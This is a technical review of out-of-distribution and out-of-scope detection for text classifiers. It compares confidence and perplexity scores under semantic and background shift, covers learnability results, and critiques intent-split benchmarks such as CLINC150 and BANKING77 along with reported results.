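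To create semantic shift, Arora and colleagues used 40 semantic and 160 background features and varied r, the share of semantic features that ID and OOD inputs have in common, in steps of 10 percentage points. In the plotted results, both detectors were nearly perfect when r was 0% and close to chance when it was 100%. In between, the classifier's confidence generally beat the density p(x). A larger r is therefore a weaker shift, which fits the paper's term "overlap rate" but contradicts its statement that a larger r means a stronger shift.

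A simplified version of this set-up shows the source of that advantage. Suppose 20 of the 40 semantic features lose their class signal, so their mean becomes 0. The classifier's log-odds, which rank inputs in the same order as MSP, then average 80 for ID inputs and 40 for OOD inputs. The standard deviation is about 13 for both, which gives an AUROC of about 99%. The density depends on the squared distance to the nearest class mean, which averages 200 for ID inputs and 220 for OOD inputs, with standard deviations of 20 and 22. Its AUROC is only about 75%, because the 180 features that didn't change add noise to the distance.

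For background shift, the researchers added the same amount to every background feature. Density did better as the shift grew, but the classifier's confidence did not improve at all. In the simplified version, moving 160 background features by 0.5 each results in an AUROC of about 90% for density and exactly 50% for confidence. This result was almost guaranteed because the simulation sets the background weights to zero. The simulation explains the mechanism, but finding out how often it matters requires tests on real text.

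### Two manipulations of real text

For the tests on text, Arora and colleagues computed MSP with RoBERTa and perplexity with GPT-2, after fine-tuning both models on the ID data. They chose versions of similar size, with 110 and 117 million parameters respectively, so that model size would not determine the result.

They first changed the background of SST-2, a collection of one- or two-sentence film reviews. They appended passages from Wikipedia to the ID reviews and passages from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, to the OOD reviews. The passages were 25 to 200 words long and unrelated to the reviewer's opinion of the film. Perplexity separated the two sets better as the passages grew longer, and it was more sensitive to their length than MSP was. The longest passages are far longer than the reviews themselves, which is a stronger shift than most users would produce.

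For semantic shift, they used HuffPost news stories in 41 categories. They began with the 40 most frequent categories as ID data and moved them to the OOD data ten at a time. MSP improved as more categories moved. This manipulation is less clean than appending passages, because each move also leaves the classifier with fewer categories to learn, and that alone could change how informative its confidence is.

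### Fourteen pairs of data sets

The main experiment used 14 pairs of existing data sets, two with semantic shift and 12 with background shift. In the first semantic pair, the five most frequent news categories are ID and the other 36 are OOD. In the second, four of the 14 topics in DBPedia, a set of Wikipedia texts, are ID and the other ten are OOD. The background pairs keep the task and change the source. Six pair SST-2, IMDB (longer film reviews) and Yelp with one another. The other six do the same with the natural language inference data sets SNLI, RTE and MultiNLI (MNLI), the last of which draws on ten genres, from fiction to telephone conversations.

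| ID data | OOD data | Shift | Perplexity, AUROC (%) | MSP, AUROC (%) | Word-count classifier, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, top 5 categories | News, other 36 | Semantic | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.0 |
| DBPedia, 4 topics | DBPedia, other 10 | Semantic | 75.4 | 88.8 | 99.6 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | Background | 97.9 | 66.2 | 100.0 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | Background | 98.7 | 57.5 | 99.8 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | Background | 96.9 | 82.6 | 100.0 |
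| IMDB | Yelp | Background | 77.9 | 67.1 | 100.0 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | Background | 98.9 | 85.9 | 99.8 |
| Yelp | IMDB | Background | 86.6 | 61.8 | 100.0 |
| SNLI | RTE | Background | 94.6 | 78.7 | 99.8 |
| SNLI | MNLI | Background | 96.7 | 75.6 | 99.7 |
| RTE | SNLI | Background | 81.2 | 45.1 | 99.7 |
| RTE | MNLI | Background | 81.4 | 55.5 | 97.0 |
| MNLI | SNLI | Background | 75.7 | 56.1 | 99.7 |
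| MNLI | RTE | Background | 68.0 | 76.5 | 96.7 |

MSP did better on both semantic pairs, and perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background pairs. The semantic result is less well supported because it rests on only two pairs, and the result for one of them, DBPedia, depends on the metric. Perplexity had a lower AUROC than MSP there, but it also had a lower FAR95 (78.3%), which is better.

MNLI against RTE is the exception among the background pairs. A likely reason is that a language model trained on ten genres assigns low probability to fewer texts. Consistent with this, perplexity scored lowest on the two background pairs with MNLI as ID data. The classifier also lost 8.3 points of accuracy on RTE, which may have made its confidence more useful.

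A further test within MNLI supports the background result with fewer confounding differences, because all the data come from one collection with one set of labels. The researchers paired each of five genres, as ID data, with each of the other four as OOD data, which gave 20 pairs. Perplexity detected the OOD data better than MSP in all 20, with AUROCs from 60.6% to 92.7%, compared with 45.3% to 59.2% for MSP. The classifier trained on articles from the magazine *Slate* was more accurate on government documents (87.8%) than on *Slate* (82.5%), so we would not expect its confidence to fall on the government documents.

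Perplexity's advantage depends on dividing the log-probability by length. With IMDB as ID data and SST-2 as OOD, the undivided log-probability had an AUROC near zero. IMDB reviews are about a paragraph long, so almost all the shorter SST-2 reviews received higher log-probabilities than the IMDB reviews. Perplexity had an AUROC of 96.9% on the same pair.

Model size also matters. A RoBERTa model with 355 million parameters had a much higher AUROC than the smaller one on IMDB against Yelp, closing the gap with the language model, but it did about the same on the news pair. The researchers speculate that the larger classifier had learned some background features. If so, the derivation describes classifiers less well as they grow, and current models are much larger than this one.

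The last column of the table comes from a logistic regression on word counts, which the researchers trained on 80% of the test data with the ID and OOD labels revealed. They call it an oracle and meant it to estimate the best achievable performance. It is not an upper bound, because on news it scored 72.0%, while MSP reached 78.9% without any OOD examples. Word counts discard word order and treat related words as unrelated, whereas RoBERTa's pretraining already captures a good deal about both. On the background pairs, however, the oracle scored at least 96.7%. Vocabulary alone nearly separates those data sets, so a detector can do well on them without being sensitive to what the texts mean.

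### Challenge sets

Arora and colleagues also tested on eight challenge sets that other researchers had built to expose classifiers' weaknesses. One of them, counterfactual IMDB, contains film reviews that people edited as little as possible to reverse the sentiment. The other seven contain inference problems and use MNLI as the in-distribution data.

| Challenge set | How it differs from the ID data | Shift | Perplexity, AUROC (%) | MSP, AUROC (%) |
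|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual IMDB | Minimal edits reverse the verdict | Semantic | 53.5 | 63.7 |
| HANS | Template sentences share most words, but one does not follow from the other | Background | 98.3 | 55.0 |
| Negation | "and false is not true" at the end of the hypothesis | Background | 44.5 | 60.5 |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times at the end of the premise | Background | 19.6 | 51.6 |
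| Spelling errors | Misspelling of one word in the premise | Background | 43.9 | 57.7 |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" at the end of the hypothesis | Background | 42.4 | 61.7 |
| Antonym | The hypothesis repeats the premise with an opposite | Semantic | 4.5 | 55.3 |
| Numerical reasoning | The answer depends on quantities | Semantic | 27.5 | 75.8 |

Both scores mostly failed. MSP was often close to chance because many of these items reverse a spurious correlation, such as the one between shared words and inference, and the classifier stayed confident. Perplexity failed because a language model assigns a high probability to words it has just processed, so a hypothesis that repeats its premise gets a low perplexity. On Antonym, perplexity was lower for the OOD input than for the ID input in about 95% of pairs. Reversing the score would correct this, but it would also reduce the 98.3% on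 HANS to 1.7%, and developers would not know in advance whether to expect inputs like those in Antonym or those in HANS.

These results also include exceptions to the rule from the 14 pairs. MSP beat perplexity on four of the five challenge sets with background shift. The researchers attribute this to repetition and to the small size of some shifts, since adding four words to a sentence pair barely changes its average probability per token. The kind of shift can therefore help developers choose a score, but that choice can be wrong when the shift is small or repetitive.

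### Do the scores answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* goes further, arguing that no adjustment to a classifier trained only on ID data can supply what a detector needs, which is the probability that the input comes from a different distribution. MSP and the energy score instead reflect how sure the classifier is about which of its known labels to assign, and the Mahalanobis distance reflects how unusual the network's internal features are.

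Confidence fails in two ways. A classifier can have high confidence on an OOD input. For example, the bank's classifier might confidently label "what is the balance of power in Europe?" as a request for an account balance. It can also have low confidence on an ID input that fits two intents, such as a complaint about a charge on a frozen card. The researchers found both problems in images. A network trained to tell cars from trucks was as confident about dogs as about trucks, since nothing in its training rewarded features that set dogs apart. The AUROC for separating ordinary ID photographs that fit several labels from photographs of new classes was only about 60%.

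Feature distances have a version of the first problem. A network that recognised aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy gave dogs almost the same features as cats, so the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Where useful features existed, irrelevant ones obscured them. Keeping only the directions that best separated a particular OOD set raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but directions chosen for one OOD set made detection worse on others.

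The paper's evidence on text is a single experiment with BART, a 2020 language model that its developers had further trained on MNLI. BART's accuracy on MNLI was 96.3%. With SNLI as OOD data, four confidence-based scores had an FPR95 between 95.0% and 95.7%, which is no better than guessing. With QNLI, which is about whether a sentence answers a question, the FPR95 ranges from 82.6% to 88.4% in the detailed results, although the paper's main text gives a figure above 92%.

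This experiment supports the argument less than it seems to. SNLI has the same task as MNLI but takes its sentences from image captions, so it is a background shift, and the derivation by Arora and colleagues predicts that confidence will miss it. The 2025 paper itself recommends that models generalise to mild shifts of this kind. QNLI is a different task. Neither data set adds a new class to a familiar task, which is where a confident mistake would do the bank most harm. On new classes, the news and DBPedia results of 78.9% and 88.8% show that confidence can help indicate whether an input is OOD. A score can be useful even if it measures something other than whether an input is OOD, as long as the two tend to agree. The more serious difficulty is that developers cannot check that agreement without OOD data.

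The criticism also applies to perplexity. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID), and a language model trained on ID data estimates only the denominator, so a better language model is not necessarily a better detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives a one-dimensional example in which ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ID data assigns −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although an input of −2 is almost certainly ID, and its AUROC is about 85%. A very bad model of the ID data, with its mean far below zero, assigns lower likelihoods to larger numbers and reaches 92%.

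The researchers tested several popular fixes for OOD detection on images. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to MSP helped on one OOD set but gave no clear advantage on two others. Training the classifier to be unsure about a collection of outliers improved detection of most new classes but cut accuracy on altered images of the known classes by over 10%. The researchers also gave a classifier for keyboards and porcupines an extra "unknown" class, with cups and skyscrapers as examples. It detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice. Larger models did better, though even the largest model's features didn't separate some new classes from old ones. The researchers also reject ensembles and other methods that measure uncertainty about a model's parameters, because that uncertainty would vanish with unlimited ID data, while OOD inputs would still exist.

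Developers also cannot use a detector's score to identify the kind of shift and then switch to a detector that suits it. In image experiments by Jaziri and colleagues, several detectors' scores separated ID from OOD images well but were markedly less accurate at identifying which OOD collection an image came from.

### When OOD detection is learnable

Even if every existing score has blind spots, a better method might exist. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines what any method could achieve. The learner trains only on n labelled ID examples, and at test time an unknown share of the inputs comes from an unseen OOD distribution. The paper calls OOD detection learnable for a family of ID and OOD distribution pairs if a single algorithm's error approaches the best achievable error as n grows, at a rate that holds for every pair. A parallel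 definition uses AUROC instead of error.

If the family includes every possible pair, no algorithm succeeds except in trivial cases, because the two distributions in a pair can overlap. For example, "Can you help me with my account?" might come from a bank customer or from someone who has mistaken the bank for a streaming service. The best decision depends on how common the second group is, and the training data contain no information about that.

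Even without overlap, OOD detection can be unlearnable. In ordinary supervised learning, it is normally enough for the classifier's family of functions to have a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the family can produce, but Fang and colleagues prove that this is not enough for OOD detection. For fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Text of limited length technically meets that condition, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token messages. A learner that accepted only the messages in its training data would make no mistakes on OOD inputs, but it would also reject nearly every new message from a customer.

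A more practical result applies when developers have a fixed set of ID data sources. If the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable if and only if, for each ID source, a single function is nearly optimal both on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. The bank can meet this condition if its OOD inputs are visa questions and soup recipes, but not if they might include reworded balance requests. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detector to work in every setting.

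Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic because they also consider non-uniform learnability, a weaker goal than uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires a number of ID examples, fixed in advance, that is enough for every pair in the family. Under non-uniform learnability, the learner can keep collecting ID examples until it has enough for the pair at hand.

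| Assumption about the data | Learnable with as many ID examples as needed? | Learnable with a number fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD regions do not overlap | No | No |
| A known minimum distance separates the regions | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the ID or the OOD density is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum size |
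| No overlap, and the ID region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| No overlap, the ID region is convex and the ID data have a density | Yes | No |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture from an earlier paper by Fang and colleagues. Any finite sample of ID data is compatible with infinitely many OOD distributions, some of which fill the gaps between the examples. A learner that guards against all of them has to reject most ID inputs. If a share α of the inputs is OOD, no rule can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α). For the bank, with 1% of its messages OOD, this limit is 0.99%, compared with an error of 1% from accepting every message.

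Far OOD assumes a known minimum distance τ between ID and OOD inputs, so the learner can accept any input within τ of a training example. No OOD input lies that close, and the accepted region grows to cover the ID data as examples accumulate. This is the nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and τ as its threshold. For near OOD, the learner can rely on smoothness instead. If the OOD density is zero throughout the ID region and cannot rise abruptly, there is little OOD probability close to any ID example, so the learner can safely accept a sufficiently small neighbourhood around each training example.

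These guarantees apply in the space where the detector measures distance. The network that had learned aeroplanes, cats and trucks put dogs and cats in nearly the same place, although they are easy to tell apart in photographs. Two messages that a bank clerk could easily distinguish might likewise have nearly identical embeddings, and the bank would find out only by testing examples of both. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice partly because the benchmarks have convenient properties, such as a clear gap between ID and OOD data. The background pairs that word counts alone could separate are consistent with that suggestion.

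## Intent splits that hide some classes during training

Researchers can test a detector on new classes without collecting new text. They take a labelled set of user queries, remove some intents from the training data, and check whether the trained detector rejects queries with those intents. The hidden queries come from the same source as the training queries and share their style, so the shift is almost purely semantic. Lang and colleagues point out that this method works with any text classification data set.

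### The 25/50/75 protocol

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Choose 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents at random. These are the known intents.
2. Remove every query with one of the other intents from the training and validation data.
3. Train a classifier on the known intents and set its threshold or decision boundaries.
4. Test it on the whole test set. It should give each known query the right intent and put everything else in one extra class, "unknown".
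5. Repeat with new random draws of known intents and average the scores.

If a split hides the "freeze my card" intent, a bank's assistant never trains on such requests and should reject any in the test as unknown.

*Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary* (Zhang, Xu and Lin, 2020) used ten draws of the hidden classes at each ratio on three data sets, which are still the standard ones.

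| Data set | Content | Classes | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | Requests to an assistant in ten domains | 150 | 15,000 | 3,000 | 5,700 |
| BANKING77 | Customer queries to a bank | 77 | 9,003 | 1,000 | 3,080 |
| StackOverflow | Titles of programming questions | 20 | 12,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

The CLINC150 test set contains 4,500 in-scope queries, 30 for each intent, and 1,200 out-of-scope queries, which match none of the 150 intents. Those 1,200 count as unknown in every draw. BANKING77 has no out-of-scope queries. All its intents belong to one domain, so a hidden intent often closely resembles a known one.

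*TEXTOIR* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) is a toolkit that automates the procedure. The user picks a data set, a detection method, the share of intents to treat as known and the share of training queries to label. The toolkit also supports open intent discovery, which groups the rejected queries into new intents. It helps comparisons mainly because researchers who reuse its random seeds hide the same intents for every method.

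### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of all test queries that get the right label, where "unknown" is the right label for every hidden or out-of-scope query. The F1 score of a single class combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of queries the system correctly puts in the class, FP is the number it wrongly puts there, and FN is the number that belong there but that it puts elsewhere. F1 on known intents is the average over the K known classes, and F1 on unknown intents is the score of the one extra class. Many papers also report an overall F1, which averages all K + 1 classes.

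These summaries give the unknown class very different weights. With 25% of the CLINC150 intents known, unknown queries make up 80% of the test set but count as only one of 39 classes. A system that rejects every query has an accuracy of 80% but an overall F1 of about 2%.

This literature often reports F1 instead of AUROC because its systems must both classify known intents and detect unknown ones. AUROC measures only detection, so a system could score 100% and still confuse a balance request with a card request. Some systems also don't produce the single familiarity score that AUROC needs to rank queries. For example, Zhang, Xu and Lin's adaptive decision boundary (ADB) method draws a ball with a learned radius around the average embedding of each known intent, and rejects any query that falls outside all the balls.

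A drawback of F1 is that it depends on the threshold. In the same study, MSP with a fixed threshold of 0.5 had an F1 on unknown intents of only 41.4% on BANKING77 when 25% of intents were known. This score is weak evidence of how well MSP ranks queries, since a higher threshold would have rejected more of them.

### Why scores at different ratios cannot be compared

F1 also depends on how common unknown queries are. A system that rejects everything has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the unknown share π, so its F1 on unknown intents is

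F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

When 25% of its intents are known, CLINC150 has 1,140 test queries from the 38 known intents. Another 3,360 come from the other 112 intents and 1,200 from the out-of-scope set, so 4,560 of the 5,700 queries (80%) are unknown. A model that rejects every query therefore gets an F1 of 0.89 on the unknown class. When 75% of intents are known, the unknown share falls to about 41% and this F1 to 0.58.

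The last column of the next table is for a hypothetical detector that always catches 90% of unknown queries and wrongly rejects 10% of known ones.

| Data set | Known intents | Unknown share of test | F1 on unknown, rejecting everything | F1 on unknown, invented detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 25% | 80% | 89% | 94% |
| CLINC150 | 50% | 61% | 75% | 92% |
| CLINC150 | 75% | 41% | 58% | 88% |
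| BANKING77 | 25% | 75% | 86% | 93% |
| BANKING77 | 50% | 51% | 67% | 90% |
| BANKING77 | 75% | 25% | 40% | 82% |

The detector is equally good in every row, yet its F1 on BANKING77 falls by 11 points between the lowest and highest ratios. ADB's published scores show the same pattern. Its F1 on unknown BANKING77 intents was 84.6% at 25% known and 66.5% at 75% known, which looks like a decline. But the first figure is slightly below what rejecting everything would score, and the second is 27 points above it. (ADB also labelled known queries, which a system that rejects everything cannot do.)

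### The strongest like-for-like results

The best recent comparison under a single set-up comes from Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification*. They ran ten methods in TEXTOIR, all built on BERT, a small language model from 2018, with five draws per ratio. Their own method, EliDecide, replaces ADB's balls with ellipsoids. It accepts a query with embedding z if

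‖A(z − c)‖ ≤ Δ

where c is the centre of the nearest known intent, Δ is the average distance of that intent's training queries from c, and A is a matrix that the method learns for each intent. The matrix can stretch the boundary in directions where the training queries vary a lot, much as the Mahalanobis distance does. To keep the ellipsoids from growing too large, EliDecide also trains on artificial unknowns, which it makes by blending the embeddings of three queries with different intents.

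The standard deviations in this table are the square roots of the variances that Zou and colleagues report.

| Data set | Known intents | EliDecide, overall F1 (SD) | Best other method, overall F1 (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 25% | 84.5 (2.2) | KNNCL, 82.1 (1.5) |
| CLINC150 | 50% | 88.6 (0.8) | DA-ADB, 86.6 (0.9) |
| CLINC150 | 75% | 90.2 (0.3) | DOC, 89.6 (0.5) |
| BANKING77 | 25% | 77.8 (2.5) | KNNCL, 77.3 (3.4) |
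| BANKING77 | 50% | 83.7 (1.3) | CLAB, 83.2 (1.0) |
| BANKING77 | 75% | 86.8 (0.9) | DOC, 86.8 (0.6) |
| StackOverflow | 25% | 84.4 (2.4) | DA-ADB, 83.4 (2.8) |
| StackOverflow | 50% | 87.1 (1.7) | DA-ADB, 86.8 (1.3) |
| StackOverflow | 75% | 88.0 (1.1) | CLAB, 87.6 (0.7) |

EliDecide's lead is larger than the spread on CLINC150 but smaller than the spread on the other two data sets. On BANKING77 at 75% known, it is level with DOC, a method from 2017. Every method used the same seeds, so comparing them draw by draw could still reveal a small but consistent advantage. The paper reports paired tests with p-values below 0.05 against every other method. But the test statistics are consistent with comparing nine pairs of averages, one for each row of the table, so they don't establish a lead on any particular data set. The nine pairs are also not independent, because each data set supplies three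 of them, at different ratios of known classes.

Much of the improvement over ADB seems to come from better embeddings rather than the shape of the boundary. On CLINC150 with 25% of intents known, ADB's overall F1 was 79.2%. Plain balls around EliDecide's embeddings, each just large enough to hold 97.5% of its intent's training queries, reached 83.2%, and the ellipsoids reached 84.5%. But the best ball size changed with the share of known intents, and a developer could not have known it without test results.

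The choice of hidden intents probably causes most of the spread. In *DeepOpen*, Song, Naseem and Yuan (2026) trained a BANKING77 classifier with no intents hidden. It averaged 94.04% accuracy over three seeds and reached 94.12% with the best seed, which they picked after seeing the test results. That 0.08-point difference is far smaller than the standard deviations of 1 to 3 points across draws of hidden intents. Results also vary between papers. With 25% of intents known, ADB's overall F1 on BANKING77 is 71.6% in the original study and 73.2% in the one by Zou and colleagues, a larger gap than that between the two best methods.

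Zou and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model from 2024, on BANKING77 with 25% of intents known. They asked it to label each query with one of the 19 known intents or "unknown". Its accuracy was 23.6% without further training and 26.0% after training on the known intents. Known queries make up 24.7% of the test set, so the further-trained model did about as well as a system that labels every known query correctly but never rejects anything. When they used the further-trained model only to produce embeddings for the ellipsoids, accuracy rose to 83.7%, still below the 85.8% with BERT. The weakness was therefore mostly in how the model used the "unknown" option. Current models are far more capable, so these results are a poor guide to how they would perform.

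### Eight data sets with a quarter of the examples hidden

Qian, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*, report F1, AUROC and FPR95. They built their test for IBM's virtual assistant platform and used eight data sets, including CLINC150 and BANKING77. Where a data set had no out-of-scope queries, they hid intents covering about 25% of the training examples. They chose these intents only once, so the results don't show how much scores vary with the choice. Their "Stack Overflow" data set is different from the usual one, and its only hidden class is Python questions.

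The study departed from the usual protocol in a more important way by giving the systems the hidden queries as labelled examples of what to reject. A company might do this if it already knows which requests its assistant cannot handle. The study compares four designs and averages their scores over the data sets.

| Design | Accuracy | F1 on known | F1 on unknown | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
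| Intent classifier with an extra "unknown" class | 74.3 | 72.8 | 74.1 | – | – |
| Intent classifier's top confidence | 79.2 | 78.0 | 70.0 | 87.5 | 44.5 |
| Separate accept-or-reject model, then intent classifier | 82.5 | 77.9 | 76.8 | 91.7 | 30.3 |
| Discounted confidence | 84.7 | 79.7 | 80.6 | 92.6 | 27.2 |

The last design, which the researchers proposed, multiplies the classifier's confidence by a factor that shrinks as the query gets further from the stored training examples. If the classifier is 90% confident about a query whose cosine distance to the nearest example is 0.8, the final score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18. This is below the platform's default threshold of 0.2, so the assistant rejects the query. At a distance of 0.6, the score would be 0.36 and the assistant would accept the query.

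The designs in this table rank in the same order by F1 and by AUROC, but not on HINT3, a group of three small data sets meant to resemble real customer data. There, the separate accept-or-reject model had a higher AUROC than the top-confidence design (81.4% against 77.0%) but a much lower F1 on unknown queries (45.3% against 57.9%). It ranked queries better, but its threshold was wrong for those data. Even the best design had an F1 of only 60.1% on unknown queries, while rejecting every query would have averaged about 79%.

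### Training or tuning on the hidden intents

Qian and colleagues also tested systems trained on examples of the intents they would have to reject. The classifier with an extra "unknown" class caught 92.8% of test queries with those intents but only 32.7% of unknown queries from other domains. Its F1 on unknown queries fell from 90.8% for the hidden intents to 46.6% for the other domains. Discounted confidence caught 80.8% of the hidden-intent queries and 71.4% of those from other domains. The paper describes the two designs as on par for the hidden intents, although discounted confidence had an F1 of 76.3% there. A system can therefore score well on hidden intents because it learned those particular intents, even if it can't recognise unfamiliar requests in general.

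This matters for the highest published scores. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues, 2024) presents DETER, a system that combines embeddings from two sentence encoders and rejects a query if the top probability is below 0.7. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) extends DETER.

| Data set | Known intents | DETER, F1 on known / unknown | DROID, F1 on known / unknown |
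|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 25% | 92.2 / 98.4 | 94.0 / 98.6 |
| CLINC150 | 75% | 92.2 / 92.5 | 93.2 / 92.5 |
| BANKING77 | 25% | 87.5 / 97.9 | 85.0 / 96.6 |
| BANKING77 | 75% | 87.9 / 93.3 | 89.1 / 91.2 |
| StackOverflow | 25% | 88.2 / 97.4 | 87.7 / 97.2 |
| StackOverflow | 75% | 88.2 / 90.4 | 87.8 / 90.1 |

When 75% of BANKING77 intents are known, DETER's F1 on the unknown intents is 24 points higher than that of DA-ADB, a refinement of ADB and the best older method in this setting. But both papers added the 1,200 out-of-scope queries from CLINC150 to the BANKING77 and StackOverflow test sets. The scores they report for older methods are close to published scores without those queries (67.3% for ADB, against 66.5% in the original paper), so they probably come from the smaller test set. This difference could account for most of the gap. If DA-ADB had a precision and recall of 69% on the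 760 hidden queries and also caught 95% of the 1,200 extra ones, which should be easy because few concern banking, its F1 would rise from 69% to 86%, removing about 17 of the 24 points.

The extra queries cannot explain the gains on CLINC150, because its standard test set already includes them. Training on the hidden intents could explain those gains. Zawbaa and colleagues write that they used unselected intents as out-of-scope examples, and both papers list 11,200 queries with hidden intents as CLINC150 training data when 25% of intents are known. But their descriptions of the method mention only blended embeddings and questions from SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering data set, as training outliers. The CLINC150 gains are impressive unless the systems trained on the hidden intents, in which case their scores should be compared with the 90.8% of the extra-class design rather than with EliDecide's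 scores.

A smaller doubt is how Rashwan and colleagues tuned the threshold. They say they used only known intents, but they also describe choosing it to separate known intents from 221 open-domain questions in a validation set. Those questions aren't hidden intents, so they give the method much less help than tuning on hidden intents would. The main results also have no measure of spread. DROID's F1 on known BANKING77 intents, with 25% of intents known, is 85.0% in the main results and 90.8% in a later experiment on encoders with what appear to be the same settings.

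Some researchers argue that using unknown examples is justified because developers usually have a few. That is reasonable for a deployed assistant, and Qian and colleagues were open about doing it. But the test then needs a second group of unknown queries that were not used in training or tuning, and their test included one.

### Overlapping intents and label errors

Choosing the hidden intents at random can separate intents with similar meanings. BANKING77 has separate intents for verifying one's identity, being unable to verify it and asking why verification is necessary. When half the intents are known, about three random draws in four will hide at least one of these three and keep at least one other. The message "the app won't take my passport photo" might then belong to a known intent or a hidden one, and two bank clerks could disagree about which.

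One reply is that assistants face this same problem. According to Qian and colleagues, designers expect an assistant to notice relevant but unsupported requests, even when these closely resemble supported ones. That is a good reason to keep related intents in the test, but some queries fit a known and a hidden intent equally well, and no detector can sort those. Hiding whole domains would avoid most such cases. *Integration of Old and New Knowledge for Generalized Intent Discovery* (2025) uses both this kind of split and a split by single intents on CLINC150. However, its task is discovering new intents, so the model also trains on unlabelled queries from the hidden classes. For detection, comparing scores on the two kinds of split would suggest how much of the difficulty comes from closely related intents.

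Label errors cause a similar problem. The best BANKING77 classifier from Song and colleagues predicted a different intent from the label on 181 of 3,080 test queries, and some of those labels may be wrong. Suppose 5% of the test labels are wrong, and each wrong label is equally likely to be any other intent. A perfect detector would then have an F1 on unknown intents of about 99% when 25% of intents are known and 96% when 75% are known, because some queries labelled with a known intent would actually express a hidden one, and vice versa. Errors in the training data can do more damage. Researchers remove hidden intents by label, so a hidden-intent query mislabelled with a known intent stays in the training data and trains the classifier to accept requests it should reject.

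The wrong labels are the same for every method in a draw, so they are unlikely to reverse a 5-point gap, but they could easily account for the half-point leads at the top of the BANKING77 table.

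## Queries written or collected to be out of scope

In a hidden-class split, every query that a system should reject belongs to an intent that someone thought worth supporting. Users of real assistants also make requests that fit none of the intents their designers listed. To test how systems handle such requests, researchers have paid people to write out-of-scope queries, and a few have taken them from the logs of working chatbots.

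### The construction of CLINC150

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the data set now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 in-scope queries, spread evenly over 150 intents in 10 domains such as banking, travel and small talk, and 1,200 out-of-scope queries. Crowd workers wrote the queries for $0.20 a task. Some tasks asked workers for questions and commands they might use with an assistant on a given topic, and the researchers grouped the answers into intents by hand. Other tasks then collected more queries for each intent by asking workers to rephrase a request or respond to a scenario.

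Some of the out-of-scope queries are mistakes by workers, who wrote them for one of the 150 intents but produced queries that matched none. The rest are answers to prompts on topics that the researchers found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with at most four queries from any prompt. Only about 69% of the queries from these prompts were really out of scope, so they had to be checked by people with expert knowledge of all 150 intents. Typical out-of-scope queries are "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom".

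Each intent has 100 training queries, 20 validation queries and 30 test queries. The out-of-scope queries divide into 100 for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing. All of a worker's in-scope queries went into the same split, because one person's requests tend to resemble each other and near copies in the test set would make it too easy. For out-of-scope queries, the researchers kept each prompt's answers together instead. (Studies that hide intents at random often put all 1,200 out-of-scope queries in the test set, so its size varies between papers.)

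The data set has three variants that simulate a shortage of data. Small halves the training queries to 50 per intent, Imbalanced gives each intent 25, 50, 75 or 100 of them, and OOS+ raises the number of out-of-scope training queries from 100 to 250.

Larson and colleagues compared three ways of deciding what to reject:

- an extra class, where the classifier learns "out of scope" as a 151st intent;
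- a threshold on MSP;
- two stages, where one classifier decides whether a query is in scope and another assigns the intent.

BERT had the best in-scope accuracy with all three. Its 2019 results with the extra class and the threshold were as follows.

| Training data | Extra class, in-scope accuracy / out-of-scope recall | Threshold, in-scope accuracy / out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 96.9% / 40.3% | 96.2% / 52.3% |
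| Small | 96.4% / 40.9% | 96.2% / 58.9% |
| Imbalanced | 96.3% / 43.8% | 95.9% / 52.8% |
| OOS+ | 96.7% / 59.2% | – |

The extra class did badly on the full data, probably because it had only as many training examples as any single intent but had to cover everything else a user might say. Adding 150 examples raised BERT's recall by 19 points. The researchers tried the two-stage design only on OOS+. Its recall was 46.5% when they balanced the classes by cutting the in-scope training data to 1,000 queries, and 40.4% when they instead added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences as out-of-scope examples. Wikipedia sentences look so unlike requests to an assistant that a classifier can learn to reject them by style alone.

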